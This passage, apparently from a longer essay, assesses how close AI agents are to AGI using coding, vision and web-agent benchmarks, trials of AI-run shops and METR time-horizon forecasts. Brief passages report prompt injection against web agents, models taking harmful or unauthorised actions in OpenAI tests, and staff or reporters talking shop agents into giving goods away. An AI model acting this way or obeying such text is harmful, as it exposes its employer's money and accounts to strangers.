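Experiments support a modest version of the argument. In *PAL* (2022), Gao, Madaan and colleagues had a language model answer school maths problems by writing a short program, which an ordinary computer then ran. Using this method, the coding model Codex scored 15 percentage points higher than PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that reasoned in words. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024), Wang, Chen and colleagues found that agents' success rates were up to 20% higher when they could act by writing Python than when they had to issue commands in a fixed format. One short program can rename fifty files and carry on if the twelfth is missing, while an agent limited to single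 commands would need at least fifty steps.

But somebody has to know what the tool should do. Suppose an executive asks for a program that forwards only the important emails. Connecting to the mailbox is routine, but defining "important" is difficult and takes more than programming skill. The system could have the program use a language model to classify each message. That might work well, but the result would then depend on the model's judgement of people and business. Deep Blue's engineers didn't have this problem because chess has exact rules that determine who wins.

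A related objection is that code is unusually easy to check. During training, a system can attempt a programming task thousands of times, run the tests after each attempt, and be rewarded when they pass. Advice to a grieving client can't be tested as easily. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, proposes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that how easily AI can be trained to solve a task is proportional to how easily its results can be verified. If this is even roughly right, AI systems will be better at coding than at most other work that people find similarly difficult, and their coding will make them seem more capable at that other work than they are.

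METR's study of maintainers fits this explanation. The agents did well on what the tests measured and much worse on readability and style, which tests mostly don't measure. Both were part of the same task, in the same language and project, so the gap is hard to attribute to a lack of programming knowledge.

Code is also unusually well covered in training data. Programmers have published enormous amounts of it, often with the bug reports, corrections and discussions that led to the final version, whereas lawyers rarely publish their contract drafts with colleagues' comments. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tested how much familiarity matters in *SWE-Bench Pro*, which includes tasks from companies' private code that models are unlikely to have seen. GPT-5 solved about 23% of the public tasks and 15% of the private ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved about 23% and 18%. The private tasks may have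 been harder. But even if familiarity explains the whole drop, both models kept most of their success rate on unfamiliar code, so they were doing more than recalling old answers.

Some direct evidence also suggests that learning to code helps models with other tasks. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared models trained with and without code in their data. Adding code improved results on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% in relative terms, and on general knowledge by up to 4.2%, while making the models about twelve times better at coding. The models were small by current standards, so the exact figures may not hold for larger ones. Coding seems to share something with general reasoning, though training on code still mostly improves coding.

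Models can rank differently on coding than on overall ability. Argon scored well enough on DeepSWE to make a headline, but Cross notes that Artificial Analysis placed it several points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on its combined intelligence index.

Solving contest problems would show little about what else the three-ability system can do. Finishing small projects from a brief shows that it can turn a loose request into definite steps, notice when something has gone wrong and try another approach, all of which are useful well outside programming. This is good evidence that the system could also clean up a company's accounts data or draw up a rota for twelve nurses, because those jobs have clear goals and mistakes show up quickly, but much weaker evidence that it could tell which of the nurses is about to resign.

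## Understanding images and acting across the web

Most agents that use websites work from screenshots, so they can act only on what they see in them. An agent that misreads a calendar will book the wrong day however well it plans. It therefore makes sense to examine image understanding and web use together.

### One cycle at the screen

Suppose a user wants a train to Leeds that arrives before ten on Friday. The agent repeats a short cycle until it finishes or gives up:

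1. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the request and a record of earlier actions.
2. The model finds the element it needs, such as the date box, and works out where it is on the screen.
3. The model chooses an action, which might be clicking at a certain point, typing, scrolling or waiting.
4. The harness carries out the action and takes another screenshot, which may show an open calendar, an unchanged page or an advertisement covering everything.

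Each cycle starts with a new screenshot, so checking the result of the last action takes almost no extra work. But the model has to check the right detail. If the calendar has opened on next month, clicking on Friday will appear to work but select the wrong date.

Some agents read the page's underlying code instead, where a button may have a name, so the model doesn't have to find it by sight. This works well on carefully labelled pages but badly on scanned maps or charts. Many agents use both methods.

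Researchers can test the second step separately. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) built *ScreenSpot-Pro* from screenshots of professional software, such as design and engineering programs. The model reads an instruction and must pick a point inside the right button or icon. The targets fill 0.07% of the picture on average, which on a 4K screen is a square about 76 pixels wide. The best model at the time scored 18.9%. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 92.7% for that model, up from 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding the button is no longer the main difficulty for the best systems.

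### Naming, reading and reasoning about space

Someone who glances at a photograph of a kitchen can name the kettle, read the wall clock, and see that a cup will fall if anyone opens the drawer beneath it. All three count as understanding the image, but AI systems have been much better at some than at others.

Naming what an image shows was the earliest part of image understanding to develop. By 2015, the best programs made slightly fewer mistakes than a trained person at sorting photographs into the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard test. Programs can still misname an object when the right answer depends on its surroundings. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum report about Luna, an AI agent that manages a shop. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the shop floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove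 it. A person might make the same mistake once, but would stop after trying to pick up the cover.

Models became better at reading charts, screens and documents later, and very quickly. *CharXiv* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) tests models on charts from scientific papers, and its harder questions require combining several parts of a chart. On those questions, people scored 80.5% and GPT-4o scored 47.1%. A year later, GPT-5 scored about 81%.

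Sheet music is a harder test of reading because moving a dot slightly up the page changes the note. OpenAI had its models transcribe sheet music for string quartets and graded the transcriptions by how many corrections they would need, with 1 meaning none. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 and Astra scored 0.84.

Reasoning about space and change has been the weakest of the three. *BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) collects tasks that people can do almost at a glance, such as judging which of two marked points is nearer the camera. People scored 95.7% and GPT-4 with vision scored 51.3%, while guessing would have scored about 38%. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses short videos in which objects behave normally or do something impossible, such as vanishing behind a screen. People told the two apart almost perfectly, while most models did about as well as chance.

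Models read clock faces much less accurately than people do, although the task seems to need only reading. In 2025, Alek Safar's ClockBench found that people read them correctly 89.1% of the time, while the best of 11 models managed 13.3%. Stanford's *AI Index 2026* put the best model at 50.1%, a rapid improvement that still left a large gap. Reading a clock requires judging the angles of two hands and relating one to the other, which is probably why it resembles the spatial tasks more than chart reading.

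One plausible explanation for the pattern is that models learn about images largely from the text that accompanies them. A photograph's caption often identifies a clock and occasionally gives the time it shows, but hardly ever includes which of two cups is nearer the camera. People learn spatial relations like this by moving around and reaching for objects.

Most of these tests also give the model one fixed picture. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, distinguishes this from tasks in which the agent can explore its surroundings to find the answer. A web agent falls between the two. It can't walk round a hotel room in a photograph, but it can zoom in, open the next photograph or look for a floor plan, so it may do better at a real errand than its score on single pictures suggests.

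### GPT-5's vision score

*A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 only 4 of the 10 points for vision in October 2025. The model earned 2 of those for producing images and the other 2, out of a possible 7, for understanding them. Besides recognising objects, the seven points for understanding cover noticing what is missing from a picture of an object, judging whether a video clip shows something implausible, solving spatial problems, and searching a crowded scene quickly.

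The low score is consistent with other results from that period. GPT-5 could answer questions about charts roughly as well as a person, but that skill adds little to the score because the list of abilities focuses on visual tasks that people find effortless. GPT-5 would have scored higher on a list based on office work.

The score is now out of date, as models have since become far better at finding small items on a screen and reading notation, and somewhat better at reading clocks. Astra also came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, where the scene changes after every action, but models usually receive those scenes as grids of numbers, which makes the test much less visual. These results don't establish what Astra would score on the seven points, though a score of only 2 would be surprising.

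The three-ability system is described as understanding photographs, charts and screens, which it could largely do by naming objects and reading text. It could then find the total on a client's receipt but still be unable to tell from two photographs whether the client's sofa would fit through the door.

### From practice pages to whole desktops

Early web agents worked on very simple pages. In *World of Bits* (2017), Shi, Karpathy and colleagues gave agents small practice pages with tasks such as clicking a certain button or picking a date. The agents saw the page, used a simulated mouse and keyboard, and learned by copying people and by trial and error. They often needed a lot of practice on each type of page.

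WebGPT, which OpenAI described in 2021, could search the real web, follow links and collect quotations to answer questions. It used a text-only browser and could not fill in forms, so it could have looked up train times but not bought a ticket.

Developers then stopped building special programs for the web and instead gave general models control of an ordinary computer. Anthropic released a version of Claude with this ability in October 2024, and OpenAI released an agent called Operator in January 2025. These models could already interpret terms such as "shopping basket" and "return journey" before they clicked on anything. This is the main reason current agents can use sites they weren't trained on, and it supports the earlier suggestion that much of the three-ability system's generality may come from its command of language.

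### How the main tests work

Three benchmarks tracked most of this progress. They differ in what the agent has to produce.

GAIA, by Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), consists of 466 questions with short, unambiguous answers. One question is how many participants a particular clinical trial had, as listed on a government website. The questions are divided into three levels, ranging from a few steps to long sequences of actions with several tools. A program checks only whether the agent's final answer matches the correct one, so GAIA tests an agent's ability to find information but hardly tests its ability to change anything.

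WebArena, by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), has 812 tasks on working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a shop's administration pages. Because the sites are copies, an agent can place an order or delete a post without affecting anyone. A program then checks the agent's answer or inspects the site, for example to see whether the right order exists. Some tasks are impossible, and the agent has to recognise this.

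OSWorld, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), extends the idea to a whole desktop. Each of its 369 tasks starts from a prepared state, such as an open spreadsheet with errors, and the agent may use any installed program. A task-specific script then checks the files or settings.

| Test | People | Best model at launch | A later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 92% | 15% (GPT-4 with plug-ins, 2023) | 67% (OpenAI's deep research agent, 2025) |
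| WebArena | 78% | 14% (GPT-4, 2023) | 58% (Operator, 2025) |
| OSWorld | 72% | 12% (2024) | 72.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2026) |

The last figure comes from the technology site GReverse, which also lists scores for Claude of 14.9% in October 2024 and 28.0% in February 2025. OSWorld's developers corrected many of its tasks in mid-2025, so the older and newer scores are not strictly comparable. However, the corrections can't explain a fivefold rise.

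The human score on OSWorld is a lower standard than it seems, because the people tested were computer science students who often didn't know the software. They failed more than a quarter of the tasks. Someone who uses spreadsheets every day would have done better at the spreadsheet tasks.

Automatic scoring can also go wrong. The correct answer to one WebArena question about journey time is 63 minutes, but researchers who checked the benchmark in 2025 found that it had accepted "45 + 8 minutes". Lassiter and Bent describe measures that score the steps an agent takes as well as the result. One gives an agent a point for each good use of a tool, and deducts a point for a misuse and half a point for ignoring a better tool. Such a measure would catch an agent that bought and cancelled two wrong tickets before buying the right one, while a check of the final state might miss those mistakes.

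### Current scores

Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, the successor to OSWorld. This score is barely comparable to Claude's nearly identical score on the original test. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, while people typically needed about two minutes per task on the original.

The 72.6% is also a partial score, which gives agents credit for unfinished work. An agent that did seven-tenths of every task would score about 70% without finishing any, and so would one that finished seven tasks in ten and failed the rest completely. An employer would much prefer the second agent. The figure also comes from the tasks that run offline, so it is only limited evidence of how agents perform on live websites.

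| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude result listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (offline tasks, partial credit) | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 91.5% | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |

OpenAI classifies AutomationBench as professional work and the first two tests as computer use. Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score on AutomationBench but still scored below 50%. On BrowseComp, Astra, its predecessor and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored within about a point of one another. Together, these results suggest that the best agents are close to solving online lookup but not office processes.

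Speed has also improved. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could fill out forms and move between web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026). Fortune called the accompanying video seamless but staged, and OpenAI states in a footnote that the clips in its announcement are edited excerpts. The simulations are better evidence. In them, Astra took about 47% less time per task than GPT-5.6 Sol and scored higher.

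### Why small errors add up

An online booking can take dozens of steps. If mistakes at different steps are independent and any mistake ruins the task, an agent that gets each step right with probability p has a pⁿ chance of completing n steps.

| Each step succeeds | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

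An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete a 50-step errand only 36% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed about 95% of the time. A tester who looked only at single steps would see a difference of less than two percentage points and could miss how much the success rates differ over the whole errand.

Sceptics have used this arithmetic to argue that long tasks will stay out of reach. The weak point is the assumption that any mistake ruins the task. People make mistakes constantly when using websites, and they mostly press the back button. If an agent notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes, a step goes wrong for good only with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), and the chance of success becomes

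(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

An agent that gets 98% of its steps right and repairs none of its mistakes completes 36% of 50-step errands. Repairing half of its mistakes raises that to 61%, repairing nine in ten to 90%, and repairing 19 in 20 to 95%. An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right and repairs nothing also completes 95%. The repairs take little time, because at 98% per step, a 50-step errand contains only one mistake on average.

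Some steps can't be undone, such as paying for a non-refundable ticket or sending an email. Suppose 3 of the 50 steps are like this and the agent repairs nine in ten of its mistakes on the others. Its success rate is then

0.98³ × 0.998⁴⁷ = 86%

Those three steps cause about 6 percentage points of failure, and the other 47 cause about 9. If the agent shows its user each of the three actions before taking it, and the user catches every mistake, the success rate rises to 91%. The strongest argument for an agent that interrupts its user is that a few questions in the right places remove a large part of the risk.

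The hard part is noticing mistakes that, unlike a page failing to load, produce no obvious error. A ticket for the wrong Friday looks just like a ticket for the right one. If the agent misread the date at the start, it will compare the booking with the wrong date in every later check and find no problem. Luna's coaster shows the same weakness. The agent checked the floor again using the same vision that had caused the mistake, and reached the same conclusion.

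Figures for Astra suggest that real errors are not spread evenly either. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu, Astra's time horizon is 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only 70 minutes at 80%. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, the 80% figure would be just under four hours. The gap most likely arises because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, so the model fails some short tasks and completes some very long ones. An employer therefore can't judge the risk of a task from its length alone.

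### What an assistant does besides errands

A good executive assistant could be clumsy with websites and still be worth keeping, because much of the job depends on memory, discretion and knowing when to ask.

Memory for preferences depends partly on the harness, because a long job eventually fills the model's context window. OpenAI describes a feature, experimental at Astra's launch, that lets the model keep notes and search earlier parts of a job. Previously, the software replaced older material with a summary, which could leave out why an attempted fix had failed. Stored notes are useful only if the agent consults them. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna wrote an attendance policy for its staff and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. The policy was still in Luna's memory, but Luna applied it only after the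 company running the experiment told it to search there.

Guarding access is difficult because a web agent processes its user's instructions and a stranger's text in much the same way, and that text can be on a web page, in an email or inside a picture. OpenAI tested its models on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol did something harmful or unauthorised in 22.0% of cases and Astra did so in 2.4%, or 1.8% with an additional automatic review. The rate on ordinary mail should be much lower, but an assistant that handles a company's bank account would also attract attackers.

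Earlier agents gave in to much gentler pressure. When Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its office, staff used the company's chat system to talk it into giving them discount codes and several free items, including a tungsten cube. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. The agent agreed but soon offered discounts again. Wall Street Journal reporters later manipulated a similar vending machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot.

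Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), from the company that set up the vending machines, found that its agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of making a profit. This fault would be easy to overlook in an assistant, because eagerness to please is useful when the assistant is pleasing its employer. But an assistant also deals with salespeople, rivals and callers who insist that the matter is urgent, and it has to disappoint many of them.

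A simple rule is for the agent to ask a question when the chance of a wrong guess multiplied by its cost is greater than the cost of the interruption. Suppose a question takes a minute of an employer's time, worth £1, and a wrong ticket would waste £200. The agent should ask whenever it estimates more than a 1 in 200 chance that it has misunderstood. The rule works only if the agent's estimates of its own uncertainty are reasonably accurate.

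Astra seems better than its predecessor at asking users for information it needs. Huxiu describes a demonstration in which both models had to make a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds without asking any questions and delivered a finished site. Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. OpenAI chose the example, so it shows that Astra can do this, but not how often it does. It also shows why the time an agent works unattended is a poor measure of its quality as an assistant.

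Lassiter and Bent cite a study in which some users misjudged when an agent needed a human to take over. An agent that rarely asks for help is riskier with such users, because they will assume nothing is wrong when it doesn't ask.

### Putting an agent in charge of a shop

The longest public trials have put agents in charge of businesses. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and told Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude, to open a store there for less than $100,000 and make a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and opened the store in April 2026, but SFist (2026) reports that it failed to schedule any staff for opening day. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

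The founders were right, although accounts differ on how much money the shop lost. Huxiu reports a loss of $62,000 in four months, without giving a source, and blames poor judgement, such as falling behind on the rent and granting leave too readily. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026), which summarises a report in TIME, puts the loss at nearly $40,000 after five months. An SFGate reporter who visited in September saw screens in the shop showing that the original $100,000 was down to $60,000, which agrees with TIME.

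The lower figure is more credible because two reports support it, and one of them is based on the shop's own display. The $62,000 figure may include unpaid bills, or someone may have confused the money lost with the money left, which would have been about $62,000.

*On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name from the shop's first weeks, gives a more favourable account. It lists decisions made without prior human approval, including orders for tinned seafood and changes to staff schedules, and says Luna went to its human board when a checkout tool broke. SFGate's reporter thought that people still had to approve everything Luna decided. The post is weak evidence of Luna's independence because it is the output of the system being judged. But people did review the dismissal of the employee who was always late, and they may well have checked other serious decisions while letting routine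 orders through unreviewed.

The staff's descriptions are probably the most informative. One clerk, Felix Carson, told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside "an AI that has a checklist". Luna kept track of deliveries and wrote to suppliers. When it told him to look for something in the back, he sometimes ignored it to avoid leaving the shop floor empty. He still called it a "decent manager" and liked its flexibility about time off. An employee who spoke to Pirate Wires called Luna "a damn near non-entity".

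Andon Labs' second business, a café in Stockholm, had similar problems. Google's Gemini runs it under the name Mona. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and it ordered too much bread on some days and none on others. An Andon Labs employee blamed the model's limited context, saying that Mona forgot orders once they dropped out of the text it could take in.

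Forgetting doesn't explain all of Mona's mistakes. In two cases, it had the facts it needed but didn't put them together. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's description of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that they would probably explode. Mona also tried to stop fresh tomatoes from spoiling by buying 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for sandwiches.

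By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Some of that spending was on setup, so the early figures made the business look worse than it was, but later figures were not much better. In *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, Tuutti (2026) found in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

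Neither trial included a human manager with the same budget and premises. Many new cafés run by people lose money in their first seven months, and some customers may have stayed away because an AI was in charge, so the losses alone are poor evidence about the agents' ability. The eggs and the forgotten shifts are better evidence, because few competent managers would have made those mistakes.

The models used in these trials also matter. Luna started on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came out in February 2026. Astra's notes and willingness to ask questions address two of the faults the trials exposed, but nobody has published a trial of similar length with a model of Astra's class.

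One important way the trials are harder than an assistant's job is that Luna had to decide what the shop should sell, which an assistant's employer would normally decide. Luna chose board games, paperbacks and soap dispensers that few people wanted. The tasks an assistant would do, such as writing to suppliers, filling in permit applications and arranging interviews, mostly went well, and the three-ability system should be able to do them too. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, thinks the agents do better the simpler the business is. An employer could simplify the agent's work by having it handle the supplier emails and ordering the eggs themselves.

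## What being near to AGI could mean

Huxiu points out that three OpenAI leaders gave different accounts of the company's progress towards AGI within ten days, around the release of GPT-6 Astra. Altman said OpenAI wasn't quite there but by the end of 2026 would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way there. Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. When one asked whether this was an official announcement, he replied that AGI was now more of a spiritual concept.

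Altman and Chen may not disagree, because Altman gave a date and Chen gave a proportion. Even if a system is 80% of the way to AGI, the last 20% may take more work than everything before it.

### Score, time and missing parts

A system is near AGI in score if it gets almost as many points on a stated scale as an AGI would. It is near in abilities if it lacks only a few of those that AGI requires. It is near in time if developers could soon turn it, or something built in the same way, into AGI. Being made shortly before AGI is not enough, because a pocket calculator made a week before the first AGI would then count as near in time.

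Three invented systems show how far these senses can come apart. Each has scores for ten abilities, worth 10 points apiece.

| System | Score | Missing abilities | Time to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: full marks on nine abilities, zero on long-term memory | 90 | 1 | unknown, because nobody knows how to build the memory |
| B: 6 out of 10 on every ability | 60 | 0 | two years, at 20 points a year |
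| C: full marks on five abilities, zero on the rest | 50 | 5 | six months, because other programs have the five and engineers only need to connect them |

A is nearest in score, B in missing parts and C in time, although C has the lowest score and lacks the most.

The number of missing parts also depends on how one divides them. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, argued in early 2026 that AI agents still lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. These could count as two gaps or one, since an assistant that forgets every correction can't learn much on the job.

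Nearness in time can change while the system stays the same. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. By then, roughly, a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before this update, the most bullish of the forecasters had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They changed their forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

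If they are right, the three-ability system is closer to AGI in time than it was a year ago, even though its abilities haven't improved. Nearness in time is therefore useful for planning for AGI's arrival, but it is a poor way to judge the system.

### AGI for an hour or a day

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2023 treating AGI as a matter of degree and measuring it in time. On his scale, a system is a "1-hour AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who are given an hour. The system itself has no time limit, though Ngo expected that if it could do a task at all, it could usually do it cheaply.

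| Level | Some of Ngo's examples |
|---|---|
| 1 second | recognising objects in pictures, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | answering questions about a short text or video, looking up a fact, blurring an image |
| 1 hour | sitting an exam, diagnosing a patient, running errands online, learning the rules of a new game |
| 1 day | developing an app, negotiating a business deal, reviewing a scientific paper |
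| 1 month | founding a company, supervising a large project, writing an operating system |
| 1 year | almost everything |

Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were 1-second AGIs, close to the 1-minute level and a couple of years from the 1-hour level.

The three-ability system can do tasks from several rows: it recognises objects, runs errands and develops small apps, some of which would take a person a whole day to build. But reaching a level requires beating most experts at most of its tasks, and nothing in the system's description suggests that it can negotiate a deal or diagnose a patient. A real system of this kind would probably come close to the 1-minute level, where much of the work is reading and using a computer, but manage only part of the 1-hour level.

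The system may not even reach the 1-second level. It might build a dentist's booking page but misjudge which of two cups is nearer the camera, which a person can see at a glance. Ngo's scale works best if a system that can do long tasks can also do short ones, and this is often not true of AI systems.

Another difficulty is that the time an expert takes to answer a question leaves out the time spent learning. A chess grandmaster may find a good move in a second, but only after years of study. An engineer who has spent two months designing an unusual sensor can say at once what a weaker laser would do to it. Ngo would reply that working out how the sensor behaves is a task of a month or more and belongs higher on the scale. That seems fair, but then a task's length has to include the time a person needs to learn how to do it.

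### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizons also use human time as the unit, but they cover a much narrower range of work, mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, or an estimate if METR has no reliable times.
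2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the task's length.
5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the fraction is 1/2 whatever the value of b.

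A model with a two-hour horizon can be much more likely to succeed at some two-hour tasks than at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

By early 2026, the best models were becoming too capable for the test to measure well. METR (2026) had expanded it to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from a long afternoon's work to more than a week's. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on this set of tasks.

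METR therefore added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) equates the new horizons with about a working week. That is generous, because 27 hours is less than three and a half eight-hour days. Faisal also notes that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

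The results were much worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

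A system with a 27-hour horizon is not a "27-hour AGI" on Ngo's scale, which requires better results than most experts on most cognitive tasks. METR's figure means a 50% chance of success on one family of tasks, and METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### From 27 hours to a month

People often extend METR's trend to predict when AI will be able to do a month's work. A full-time month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings needed is

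log₂(167 / 27) ≈ 2.6

At 3.6 months per doubling, this takes about 9.5 months, until September 2027. At METR's older estimate of seven months per doubling, it takes about 18 months, until the middle of 2028.

The choice of pace matters a great deal. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, put growth in horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) made up a sizeable share of computing spending. After that, developers can't expand this training much faster than their total computing power. By November, METR's figures had not shown the slowdown.

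Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers the opposite possibility, that AI speeds up AI research and the gains compound. In that case, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The 3.6-month doubling time doesn't show which possibility will happen, because it measures only past progress.

The starting point is uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would move the September 2027 date by a little over four months.

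Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor doesn't necessarily make it harder for an AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks hardly became harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. The steady rise is mildly reassuring for the extrapolation to longer tasks, but METR's older set has too few long tasks to show whether it continues up to a month.

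The extrapolation's biggest assumption is about the type of task. It predicts when AI will have an even chance of completing a self-contained, clearly specified task that takes a person 167 hours and has a result a program can check. METR doesn't count easily divided work as one long task, so a thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks.

An executive assistant's month, by contrast, consists largely of separate errands, which a system with a horizon of only a few hours might handle. The rest depends on knowing the employer, the clients and what happened last week. METR compares its test conditions to those of a new hire or a freelancer with little background knowledge, but an assistant knows much more than that after a month. AI could do most of the errands well before September 2027 and still lack this knowledge long afterwards.

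### Requiring 80% success

A 50% success rate is an odd standard for an assistant, and METR also publishes time horizons for 80%. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR's horizon for GPT-5 was 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% but 25 minutes at 80%. The gap was even larger for Claude Opus 4.6, with horizons of 14 hours and 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour and 3 minutes at 80% in METR's original February 2026 estimates. METR (2026) then corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, but most of the gap remains.

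GPT-5's two figures imply that b in METR's formula is about 0.8, which would put its horizon for 99% success at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The half-minute figure is therefore not a reliable measurement, but it shows how quickly the horizon shrinks when an employer wants almost no failures.

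At 80% success, the 27-hour horizon would be about 5 hours if it fell in the same proportion as GPT-5's, or about 2 hours if it fell in the same proportion as Opus 4.6's. METR finds that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so the same doubling times can be used for both.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours (50% success) | 2.6 | 9.5 months | 18 months |
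| 5 hours (80%, in proportion to GPT-5) | 5.1 | 18 months | 35 months |
| 2 hours (80%, in proportion to Opus 4.6) | 6.4 | 23 months | 45 months |

Requiring the higher success rate roughly doubles the wait, so two people using the same data could disagree about whether a system that can do month-long tasks is "less than a year away" or "two years away."

Requiring an 80% success rate may be stricter than it sounds, since people fail some of these tasks too. METR bases a task's length only on people's successful attempts. ErnestScribbler found that including the failed attempts would raise models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

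Time horizons look far shorter on everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data on tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google gave to AI. Faisal reports that Naam's horizons at 80% success were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam calculates that estimates extrapolated from METR's trend were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.

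These comparisons use extrapolated horizons, not ones METR measured. Some of the tasks staff set may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the fast pace. Even if the real gap is several times smaller than Naam's estimate, the kind of work could matter as much as a year of model improvement.

### Borders and destinations

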